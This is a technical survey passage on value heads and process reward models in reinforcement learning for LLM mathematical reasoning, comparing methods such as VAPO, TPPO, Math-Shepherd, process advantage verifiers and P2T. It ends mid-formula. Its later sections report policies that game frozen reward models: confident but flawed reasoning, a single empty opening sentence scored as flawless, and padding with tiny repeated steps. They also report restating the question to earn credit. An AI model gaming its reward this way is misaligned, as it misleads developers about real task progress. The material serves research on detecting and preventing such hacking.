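With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO scored 38.9. Removing value pretraining lowered VAPO's score by 49 points, and removing the separate λ lowered it by 27. Removing any one of the other five changes lowered it by at most 15. A paper that reports a win over "PPO" may therefore have tested PPO without value pretraining or a separate λ, and the same algorithm can score 5 or 60 depending on the set-up. VAPO's lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for value heads themselves, because some of VAPO's other changes also help. For example, it scored 54 without the bonus for imitating correct samples.

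The best λ for the policy is still in dispute. In the VC-PPO experiments, 0.99 gave 41.9 and 1.0 gave 29.4, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found 1.0 best in their search. Yuan and colleagues argue that training the value function with a different λ adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their derivation covers only the baseline term, not the estimates of later prefixes.

VAPO relies heavily on those later estimates. It sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens, which gives GAE an effective horizon of about 5 percent of the response. For a 10,000-token response, the horizon is 500 tokens, compared with 20 at λ = 0.95. The final grade therefore has almost no direct weight in the credit for early tokens. A score of 60 would be surprising if the prepared value head carried no information about progress over that horizon.

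### TPPO: adding up changes in log-odds

Preparing the value head does not ensure that its predictions track progress from step to step within a solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the SPPO authors, tested this in *TPPO* using Qwen3-8B-Base. At five points in training, they took 64 problems with eight responses each and marked nine positions in every response, from 10 to 90 percent of its length. They sampled 128 continuations from each position, about 5.9 million in all, and checked whether the value head's prediction and the sampled success rate moved in the same direction between neighboring positions.

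A standard value head got the direction of change in the chance of success right 50.34 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last, which is slightly worse than a coin flip. In one response, the policy correctly wrote that $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then wrongly claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution. The chance of success, estimated by sampling, fell by 0.992 across that claim, while the value head's prediction rose by 0.036.

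A standard value head predicts each prefix separately, and the change between two prefixes is whatever remains after subtraction. TPPO's value head instead outputs a change at each token and adds the changes up:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

The first output sets the starting log-odds, later outputs raise or lower them, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Log-odds are a natural scale because the true changes add under Bayes' rule, as a later section explains. In the four-step example from the first section, the probabilities 0.5, 0.75, 0.125 and 0.25 correspond to a starting value of 0 followed by changes of about +1.10, −3.04 and +0.85.

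TPPO needs no step labels or extra samples. It trains every prediction on the response's final grade, using cross-entropy instead of squared error. Since the output at token $i$ affects every later prediction, its gradient is their combined error:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_\phi(s_i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big)$$

If the predictions after a token are too high for a response that fails, training lowers that token's output. The outputs are not guaranteed to match the true changes, because the final grade is the only label.

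Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained three value heads to test the design on its own. The right-hand column excludes changes smaller than one standard error of the sampled estimate.

| Value head | Direction right, all nonzero changes | Direction right, clearer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

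The cumulative design scores about two points higher than a standard value head with the same loss, although the 95 percent intervals overlap slightly. Its effect on the trained policies is much larger. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model and responses per problem | PPO | GRPO | SPPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 8 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 41.6 |
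| Qwen3-8B-Base, 8 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 1 | 37.4 | | 37.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1 | 54.0 | | 55.4 | 64.1 |

With eight responses per problem, TPPO gained 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO. The average gain was also 7.0 points on scientific coding with Qwen3.5-9B, and it was 3.6 points on the small Llama3.2-3B-Instruct.

The competing methods were not as strong as they could have been, though. Wang and colleagues describe a 200-step warm-up of the value head for the runs that vary λ but list none for the main comparison. Their version of VAPO scored 32.0 and 37.6 on the two base models, roughly level with plain PPO or below it. In describing that version, they do not mention value pretraining, the change that mattered most in ByteDance's tests.

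### Why two points of accuracy might be worth eight points of score

The accuracy test is coarse, which partly explains the result. With 128 continuations at each position and a success rate near one half, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.06. The estimates often get the direction of smaller changes wrong, so even a perfect value head would score well below 100 percent. The test also gives a drop of 0.99 the same weight as a drop of 0.01.

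The frozen-policy test leaves out feedback between the value head and the policy, whose effects can build up over training. In the full runs, where each value head trained alongside its own policy, TPPO led in direction accuracy by 3.9 to 6.8 points from update 200 onwards.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues set λ to 1, so PPO uses the value head only as a baseline and does not directly use the direction of value changes. The gain therefore has to come from less noise or from side effects of PPO's clipping and repeated updates. They did observe smaller gradients with TPPO, and the policy's choices stayed varied for longer.

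They also report that TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15.3 to 19.9 percentage points more often than PPO's, judged against advantages computed from the sampled values. This difference mostly reflects how often the sampled advantage is exactly zero, so it does little to connect the small gain to the large one. TPPO's predictions lie between 0 and 1, so its advantages are positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones. The sampled advantages have the same signs, except where all 128 continuations end the way the response did. The sampled advantage is then zero, which counts as a mismatch. PPO's policy produced more of these prefixes. At the last checkpoint, the sampled value stayed the same across 51 percent of PPO's intervals and 32 percent of TPPO's. That 19-point gap is close to the 19.4-point gain in sign accuracy, and the two figures are within two points of each other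 at every other checkpoint.

Experiments with other value heads suggest that a policy can improve a good deal even if its value head doesn't track steps any better. In *Start Classifying*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave PPO a value head that spreads probability over 101 possible values, trained it with cross-entropy on slightly blurred targets, and used the average as its prediction. The average score over five competitions rose to 18.7 percent, from 15.9 percent for a PPO baseline that already included value pretraining. On AIME 2024 responses, the old value head predicted an average of about 0.77 for successes and 0.60 for failures, while the new one predicted about 0.54 and 0.46. The new predictions were closer to the sampled success rates, though they separated right from wrong responses less. The main improvement was that the value head stopped overrating prefixes that were likely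 to fail.

SPPO scores the whole response instead of individual steps. Its value head takes only the problem as input and predicts the chance of solving it. Every token then gets the final grade minus that prediction. On a 7-billion-parameter model, SPPO scored 58.1, compared with 57.4 for GRPO and 56.4 for PPO with a value for every token.

TPPO's own outputs also look too small to reflect sudden errors. Wang and colleagues report a mean change per token of about −0.0005 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If every token in a 100-token step were two standard deviations below the mean, a prediction of 0.5 would fall only to about 0.38. The starting value is close to 0.49 with almost no variation, so the value head hardly distinguishes easy problems from hard ones at first. TPPO's value head seems to get the direction of slow trends right more often than a standard one does, but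 it seems to miss the size of abrupt drops.

A steadier baseline therefore probably explains much of the gain, but two results suggest it doesn't explain all of it. A standard value head trained with cross-entropy and outputs between 0 and 1 improved on PPO but still did worse than TPPO. TPPO also kept its lead when Wang and colleagues set the policy's λ to 0 and credited each segment of a response with the predicted change in value. In that setting, the accuracy of the predicted changes directly affects what the policy learns.

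### New problems and a changing policy

The value head's targets shift as the policy changes, so developers usually give it a higher learning rate than the policy. The rate is twice the policy's in *VAPO*, four times in TPPO's mathematics runs and five times in SPPO. A higher rate does not always solve the problem. TPPO's standard value head became less accurate during training, and Zhou and colleagues found that a standard value head's penalties for failure increasingly outweighed its rewards for success.

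Pretraining the value model on a fixed policy has limits for the same reason. In the VC-PPO experiments, value pretraining for 50, 100 and 150 steps led to AIME scores of 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1, respectively, after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining causes overfitting.

More varied responses also strain the value head. When Kazemnejad and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's choices are, from 0.6 to 1.0, PPO diverged while VinePPO learned faster. VinePPO estimates values by sampling from the current policy, so it has no value head to retrain. TPPO's PPO baseline, however, trained at temperature 1.0 without diverging.

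Most tests of value heads on unfamiliar problems use mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues trained on one collection of problems and checked their value heads on AIME 2024. For prefixes with less than a 50 percent chance of success, the standard value head's Brier score, a measure of squared prediction error, was 0.296, compared with 0.121 for their own. On AIME responses, TPPO's value head had a smaller average error than PPO's at every position, though TPPO's error grew towards the end. In SPPO, Wang and colleagues found that predictions for 200 held-out problems rose with the policy's actual success rate. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter value head, and the policy's average score of 58.6 was the highest in their comparison. Judging how hard a problem is for a policy apparently takes a much smaller model than solving it, but SPPO's value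 head is never used to judge partial solutions.

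## Step scores from a trained process reward model: Math-Shepherd and process advantage verifiers

A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label for every step, whereas a value head must infer each step's value from final grades alone. Human annotators label a step by whether it is correct. Rollout labels instead measure the chance of success, so a PRM trained on them is closely related to a value head.

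### What human step labels teach

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had annotators find the first significant error in a solution. *AutoPRM* (2024) restates the definition of such an error as a step that contains wrong reasoning or makes a correct solution impossible unless the step is revised. Steps before the error count as correct and later ones as incorrect. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback is enough to achieve a low rate of wrong final answers, but that reducing reasoning errors to a low rate requires step feedback or an approximation of it.

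*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scaled this up to 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Annotators marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous. Many later PRMs use this dataset, PRM800K.

A human label depends only on the text, so it stays valid when the policy changes. In the four-step example from the first section, the correct expansion gets a positive label even if the policy always fails afterwards.

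After the first error, correctness is harder to define, because a later step can follow logically from a false one. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, therefore define the PRM's likelihood through the position of the first error. If that is step $j$, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability that step $k$ is correct, the log-likelihood is

$$\log(1-p_j) + \sum_{k<j}\log p_k$$

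which is the cross-entropy loss from the first section, with its sign reversed and the later steps left out.

Human labels are expensive, so several groups have looked for substitutes that still measure correctness. Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without annotators or known answers. They use the probabilities that a language model assigns to a "correct" or "incorrect" marker after each step, score several solutions together, and train the PRM towards the most plausible error positions. Their PRM found first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language, using step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

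### Math-Shepherd: labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a language model that finishes partial solutions. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters each write 15 solutions to every training problem in MATH and in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without duplicates, this gives about 440,000 solutions.
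2. From the end of each reasoning step, another model, the *completer*, writes eight continuations.
3. A program checks the final answers and computes the soft or hard label described in the first section.
4. The PRM learns to predict the hard label by choosing between two special tokens at the end of each step, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential". The researchers picked hard labels because ordinary language-model training then works without changes.
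5. During PPO, the policy receives the PRM's score at the end of every step. The comparison run receives one score from an outcome reward model at the end of the response.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| PPO, outcome reward model | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO, Math-Shepherd step scores | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

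Step scores did better than the baseline in all four comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 2.4 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so Mistral's 2.3-point lead would be about 1.6 standard errors if the two runs had been tested on separate samples. The baseline used a learned outcome model, even though a program could have checked responses against the training problems' known answers, so some of the gap may come from that model's mistakes.

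Math-Shepherd adds success estimates to the return, which can count the same future success twice. A 512-token limit probably left the policy little room to increase its return by adding steps.

### A soft label is a prefix value

Write $\mu$ for the completer, $s$ for the prefix that ends with the labeled step, and $N$ for the number of continuations. Each continuation is an independent attempt by $\mu$ to finish from $s$, so the average labels are

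$$\mathbb{E}[\text{soft}] = V^{\mu}(s), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{hard}] = 1-\big(1-V^{\mu}(s)\big)^{N}$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average label, so a PRM trained on soft labels learns $V^\mu$, the same quantity that a value head learns for the current policy. With hard labels and $N = 8$, the PRM learns the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

The two targets rank prefixes in the same order but space them differently. Success rates of 0.125 and 0.25 become 0.66 and 0.90 under hard labels, while 0.5 and 0.75 become 0.996 and 0.99998. Hard labels can therefore distinguish a very poor prefix from a poor one, but they barely separate a fair prefix from a good one.

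| | Value head | PRM with rollout labels | PRM with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose continuations count | the current policy's | the completer's | nobody's |
| When it is refreshed | with every batch | usually never during the run | usually never during the run |
| What the labels cost | nothing beyond the policy's own responses | several continuations per step | an annotator's judgment of each step |
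| What it judges | the policy's chance of success | the completer's chance of success | whether the step is correct |

Rollout labels are less noisy than a value head's targets. At a success rate of one half, a single grade has a standard error of 0.5, while an average of eight grades has a standard error of about 0.18. But the labels require a lot of generation. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, labeled about a million steps with eight continuations each, or about eight million continuations for a training set of 128,000 solutions.

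One way to reduce the amount of sampling is to look only for the first bad step. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, describe how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, finds this step by binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of a failed solution, then searches the later half if any succeed and the earlier half if none do. A ten-step solution takes at most four rounds of sampling this way, instead of ten.

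A PRM needs its labels only once and can then score any number of responses with little compute, whereas VinePPO samples new continuations at every update. But the PRM's scores reflect the ability of the completer that produced its labels, which the policy may have surpassed long ago.

### Process advantage verifiers: progress for a different policy

If rollout labels always describe some fixed policy, developers can choose which one. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University focus on that choice in *Rewarding Progress*. They call the fixed policy the *prover* and reward each step according to how much it changes the prover's chance of success. A *process advantage verifier* (PAV) is a PRM trained to predict that change.

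The weight on every token in step $a_k$, written from the prefix $s_k$, is

$$\Psi_k = Q^{\pi}(s_k,a_k) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s_k,a_k)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\mu$ is now the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the prover's weight. The first term is the expected outcome reward, estimated from the policy's own responses.

Rewarding the prover's advantage rather than its success probability keeps a step from earning credit for what came before it. Suppose a strong prover solves a problem 95 percent of the time, and the policy takes a step that only restates the question. The prover's success probability after that step is still 0.95, which would be a large reward for a step that made no progress, but the advantage is 0. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded policies with a strong prover's success probabilities, the policies learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

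The prover has to differ from the policy. If $\mu = \pi$, subtracting the usual baseline turns the weight into

$$A^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\pi} = (1+\alpha)A^{\pi}$$

which only makes the update larger. This doesn't contradict VinePPO's gains from the policy's own advantages, since the identity concerns the average gradient and VinePPO makes the gradient less noisy.

PAVs also depend on crediting each step with only its own prover advantage. If a step were credited with the later ones too, they would telescope to $R - V^\mu(s_k)$, and the prover would add only a rescaled outcome reward and a baseline. PAVs therefore work only because they give up the guarantee that comes with full returns. For example, suppose the policy succeeds 60 percent of the time after one step and 50 percent after another, while the prover succeeds 30 and 40 percent of the time. At $\alpha = 5$, the value that Setlur and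 colleagues used for their smaller model, the combined weight is 0.4 higher for the second step, even though the policy succeeds less often after it.

### Which provers help

A prover has zero advantages if it fails from every prefix or succeeds from every prefix, so useful provers lie between these extremes. *Best-of-K* provers illustrate this range. They sample $K$ continuations from the base policy and succeed if any is correct, so their value is $1-(1-V^\pi)^K$. Each hard label in Math-Shepherd is one sampled outcome of a best-of-eight prover with the completer as its base policy.

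Take two possible next steps, after which the base policy succeeds 30 and 15 percent of the time:

| K | Success after the better step | Success after the worse step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Every best-of-K prover ranks steps from the same prefix in the same order as the base policy does, changing only how far apart it scores them. In search experiments with Gemma models, $K = 4$ worked best. When separate models were used as provers, the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

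Setlur and colleagues also tested provers of adjustable strength on a toy task, in which a small network had to write ten tokens containing a hidden sequence of five. Adding the prover's advantage made learning about ten times more sample-efficient, but only for provers of intermediate strength.

A short calculation shows what a prover needs. With exact values and a small step size $\eta$, the improvement that an update makes at a prefix is approximately

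$$\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_a\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

where $a$ comes from the policy. The outcome reward supplies the first term. The prover adds to it if its advantages agree with the policy's on average, and adds more if they also vary a lot between steps. It need not be a better problem-solver than the policy.

The theorem in *Rewarding Progress* gives a more favorable bound because it counts the variance of the prover's advantages as a benefit in itself, but the printed proof has a sign error between two lines. With $\alpha = 1$ and a prover whose advantages are −2 times the policy's, the bound predicts a gain at a prefix where the update favors the worse steps. The paper's practical advice to pick a prover that separates steps and roughly agrees with the policy still holds after the correction.

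If the policy fails from nearly every prefix, both terms are close to zero. A prover can then help only over many updates, by moving the policy towards prefixes from which the policy later learns to reach a correct answer.

### What PAVs gained, and what they cost

To train a PAV, Setlur and colleagues sample solutions and look for the first step from which every continuation fails. They keep the prefixes up to that point and estimate the success rate of each from 20 continuations. They then train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict these rates, and compute each step's advantage as the difference between the predictions for consecutive prefixes.

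Training with PAV rewards on MATH raised the accuracy of Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters by 11 and 15 points, respectively, over their starting checkpoints, and by more than 7 points over reinforcement learning with outcome rewards alone. It was also five to six times more sample-efficient. The best prover for both policies was the 2-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, which the policies surpassed within a few updates.

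PAV training also preserved variety. The chance that at least one of $N$ sampled answers is right was over 7 points higher than with outcome rewards for every $N$ up to 128. From $N = 64$ on, the policy trained on outcomes alone scored lower than the supervised model. A PAV can reward a promising opening in a failed response, which an outcome reward would penalize as much as every other step.

These gains are much larger than Math-Shepherd's, and larger than the 1 to 2 percent that Setlur and colleagues cite for other automatically labeled PRMs. But the sample efficiency figure covers only the reinforcement learning, not the labeling of the PAV's training data. Labeling took over 6 million continuations per base policy, with 20 for each of more than 300,000 prefixes. The complete reinforcement learning run for the smaller policy used about 320,000 responses, from 10,000 updates with a batch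 size of 32. A PAV saves computation overall only if developers reuse it for many runs, or if they can't reach the extra accuracy without it.

### How noisy are rollout labels?

Rollout labels are an imperfect measure of a step's correctness. The completer can repair an error, which makes a wrong step look right, or fail after a correct step, which makes that step look wrong.

Estimates of hard-label accuracy vary with the difficulty of the problems. Math-Shepherd checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found hard labels 86 percent accurate with four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer. Accuracy fell with more continuations, because each one gives a wrong step another chance to reach the right answer. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K, whose problems are harder. They found 61 to 67 percent accuracy across seven completers, and stronger completers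 did not reliably produce more accurate labels.

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench and in a best-of-8 test. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on solutions with and without errors. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM picks one of eight answers to each problem.

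| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench, GSM8K part | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH part | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

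The human labels cover only MATH problems, yet they generalized best to the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH. Rollout labels did best on easy problems and much worse on hard ones, where the PRM accepted only 54 percent of sound solutions. This is expected from a model that predicts success, because most attempts to complete an olympiad problem will probably fail even after a correct first step. A low score is then a fair estimate of the step's value, but it wrongly marks the step as incorrect.

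The best-of-8 ranking is nearly the reverse, although none of the four PRMs beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2. Best-of-8 checks only final answers, and on hard problems a good share of right answers come from flawed reasoning, so a PRM loses points for spotting the flaw. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for one trained on PRM800K.

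The way to combine step scores into one score for a solution also depends on the labels. For PRMs trained on rollouts, Zhang and colleagues ranked solutions best using only the last step's score. That score estimates the chance of success and already reflects all the earlier steps, whereas judgments of each step's correctness have to be combined by multiplying them or taking their minimum.

To reduce noise, they use *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and a language-model judge place the first error at the same step. About 40 percent of the 860,000 samples passed, and a PRM trained on them matched one trained on all of the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger filtered set of 1.5 million samples reached an average F1 of 73.5. Hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward.

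Xie and colleagues correct the labels instead of discarding solutions. A judge reads each successful continuation and counts it as a failure if it succeeded only by revising the step being labeled. They then train the PRM in several rounds. After each round, the PRM's prediction replaces any label that differs from it by more than a threshold. The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with the judge and 57.4 with both changes.

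Whether such repairs remove noise depends on what the PRM is for. In the four-step example, the policy's false check in step 3 helps because it leads the policy to notice its mistake. The judge would discard those recoveries and mark the step as worthless. That is right for a model that judges correctness, but it ignores a real change in the policy's chance of success. Xie and colleagues tested their PRM by ranking finished solutions and did not use it in reinforcement learning, so their results don't show which kind of label trains a better policy.

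Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a PRM to judge step correctness without any rollouts. The PRM estimates the probability that each prefix of a solution contains an error. Training fits an average of these probabilities, weighted towards the highest, to whether the final answer is wrong. Using only the maximum failed because the model learned to judge only the complete solution. The method assumes that a correct answer implies sound steps, an assumption that is least reliable on the hard problems where better labels would help most.

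### New policies and new subjects

Because the policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning, a PRM has to score text that differs from its training data. Math-Shepherd tested how well its PRM ranked solutions before and after PPO. Before PPO, picking the best of 256 Mistral solutions by PRM score beat a majority vote by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on a 500-problem subset of MATH. After PPO, it beat the vote by only 1.0 point on GSM8K and trailed it by 1.2 on MATH. Math-Shepherd suggests that the original reward model may have been too weak for the improved policy. A policy can also learn to exploit a frozen PRM's errors, which would make its scores even less reliable.

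The source of the training solutions also matters. When Math-Shepherd ranked a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model's solutions to MATH problems, a reward model trained on its own labels beat one trained on PRM800K. Math-Shepherd attributes this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's human labels covering only GPT-4 solutions, which look different from LLaMA's. In the Qwen comparison, PRM800K did better on ProcessBench, whose solutions come from many models. The two results are compatible because the first test measures how well a reward model picks correct answers, while ProcessBench measures how well it finds errors.

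PAVs held up better, and a frozen verifier continued to help policies that had surpassed its prover. This may be because the update uses differences between a PAV's estimates at successive steps. If the policy improves and the estimates of success become too low by a similar amount at every step, the error cancels.

There is little evidence from subjects other than mathematics. Math-Shepherd's PRM was tested on problems from a new source, a Hungarian school-leaving exam, but all 33 questions were mathematics. The answers it chose scored 9 points higher out of 100 than those chosen by an outcome reward model.

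### From step scores to single tokens

A step can be hundreds of tokens long, and the policy gradient needs a weight for each token. Math-Shepherd gives the score as a reward at the end of the step, and PPO spreads it backwards. PAV training gives every token in a step the same weight. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces P2T (process-to-token), which divides the score among tokens according to how strongly each one affects it.

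The influence $I_i$ of token $i$ is the drop in the PRM's score when a meaningless *null token* takes its place. Measuring this directly would take one run of the PRM per token. P2T approximates all the drops at once from the gradient of the score $R_s$ for step $s$:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R_s^{\top}\,(e_i - e_{\varnothing}), \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}, \qquad r_i = R_s\,(1 + \eta\,w_i)$$

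Here $e_i$ is the PRM's vector for token $i$, $e_\varnothing$ is its vector for the null token, and $\eta$ is now fixed at 0.5. Computing the token rewards takes only one forward and one backward pass through the PRM. The method then adds each token's reward $r_i$ to the response's GRPO advantage.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

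| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 48.0 |
| Outcome and step score, same for all tokens in a step | 50.6 |
| Outcome and P2T token rewards | 53.8 |

P2T beat plain GRPO on every benchmark for all the models compared, with average gains of 2.5 to 9.4 points. In a separate experiment on mathematics and code, it averaged 40.7, compared with 33.5 for GRPO and 36.0 for PRIME. Its gains included 3.7 and 7.7 points on two sets of programming problems, which is some evidence that PRM scores are useful outside mathematics. However, P2T had an advantage over PRIME because its PRM brought in supervision from outside the run.

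The quality of that PRM matters a lot. The same method scored 53.8, 52.4 and 50.0 with three different PRMs. Token rewards based on the weakest PRM did slightly worse than undivided step scores from the best one.

The 3.2-point gain from dividing the score is harder to explain. The weights $w_i$ sum to 1 within a step, so in a 50-token step the division adds only 1 percent to the total reward. If the step's score is 0.8, an average token gets 0.808 instead of 0.8, and a token with 30 percent of the influence gets 0.92. Doubling or halving $\eta$ changed the result by at most 0.6 points, so a small $\eta$ is enough for nearly all of the gain.

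P2T also ignores the direction of a token's influence. It uses absolute values, so a token that lowers the score of a good step earns extra reward. A version that kept the sign scored 52.6. The choice of null token made a bigger difference. P2T scored 53.8 with the padding token and 50.3 with the end-of-response marker, and the latter is no better than leaving the step score undivided. Runs with different random seeds would show how much of the 3.2 points comes from finding the tokens that matter.

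## What happens when a policy is trained against a frozen process reward model

Math-Shepherd and P2T keep their PRM fixed while the policy changes. A frozen PRM's mistakes persist for the whole run, so if it scores some kind of text too highly, each update makes that text more likely. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises but the policy gets no better at the intended task. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested how severe this can get when a PRM supplies the entire reward.

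### High scores and almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. They did one run with each of two PRMs and tracked how many answers were right, but did not use that count in the reward.

| | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| What the PRM predicts | chance that the solution will succeed | whether each step is correct |
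| Score for a response | last step's score | lowest step score |
| PRM reward in training | rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | reached 1.0 within 100 updates |
| Accuracy | peaked at 3 to 4 percent | fell to 0 |
| What the policy learned to write | elaborate but flawed reasoning | one sentence announcing a solution |

The paper's summary gives rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 percent, although only the Qwen run clearly passed 0.9. The Qwen PRM, the 7-billion-parameter model from the previous section, reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, so its skill at finding errors did not prevent the policy from earning high rewards with low accuracy.

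The Skywork run did not show whether the policy's mathematics had improved without yet producing correct answers. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by rewording its solutions to 2025 AIME problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. They therefore attribute $0.169/0.395$, or 43 percent, of the gain to style. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that the drop came from phrasing the policy had learned. The other 57 percent may not reflect better reasoning, because a solution that merely looks more complete would still look that way after rewording.

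### Why the two PRMs failed differently

The two failures follow from what each PRM learned to predict. A model that predicts success should give a low score to an opening line on an AIME problem, because most attempts fail. Near-empty text therefore earns little from Skywork's PRM, and the policy has to write something that resembles the end of a successful solution. A perfect predictor would not reward a wrong answer, because its score for a finished solution would equal the outcome reward. But a 1.5-billion-parameter network probably can't solve these problems, so it has to rely on features that tend to accompany right answers, such as detailed and confident argument. The policy can learn to produce those features without the right answer.

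The Qwen PRM scores each step for correctness, and a response's reward is its lowest step score. The policy learned to output only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, and adding steps could never raise the minimum. Even a perfect judge of correctness would give it full marks, so better step labels alone would not prevent the failure, and the reward also has to require an answer. The PRM's scores also depended little on the question, since deleting it from ordinary examples lowered them by only 0.07 on average.

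The two PRMs also differ in size, training data and the rule for combining step scores, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction target. Searching directly for inputs that inflate the scores worked well on the small Skywork PRM but failed on the Qwen PRM, even though training against it collapsed completely.

### What the experiment leaves out

The set-up made failure likely. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3 to 4 percent is about one problem. The policy could solve almost none of them at the start. Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run with a verifier's reward, and such a reward might not have raised accuracy much either. A stronger policy on easier problems has more room to improve before it starts to exploit the PRM.

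The experiment also does not show what happens when a developer combines a PRM with a verifier. If the policy sometimes solves a problem, the verifier rewards it for finishing the solution. But if every response in a group fails, the verifier adds zero to each, and the PRM alone determines which response the update favors. Such groups are common for small models. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model received no reward on 45.6 percent of MATH prompts and on 82.9 percent of prompts from a harder collection.

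### Gao and colleagues: repeated steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that simply adding step scores to a verifier's reward doesn't prevent hacking. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, giving 5 points for a right answer and adding a score for every step from a PRM trained on hard rollout labels.

The responses grew longer and filled with tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one response, steps with no content near the end scored only between 0.12 and 0.20, but each one added to the total, which reached 146.42. In tests on constructed solutions, repetition could still score higher than a correct solution with either a fixed penalty per step or division by length.

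Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit the total. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $p_k$ and cuts off anything above zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\, 0)$$

Good steps then earn nothing and weak steps cost something, so padding cannot raise the return. *Delta* pays the difference between neighboring scores in a solution of $K$ steps:

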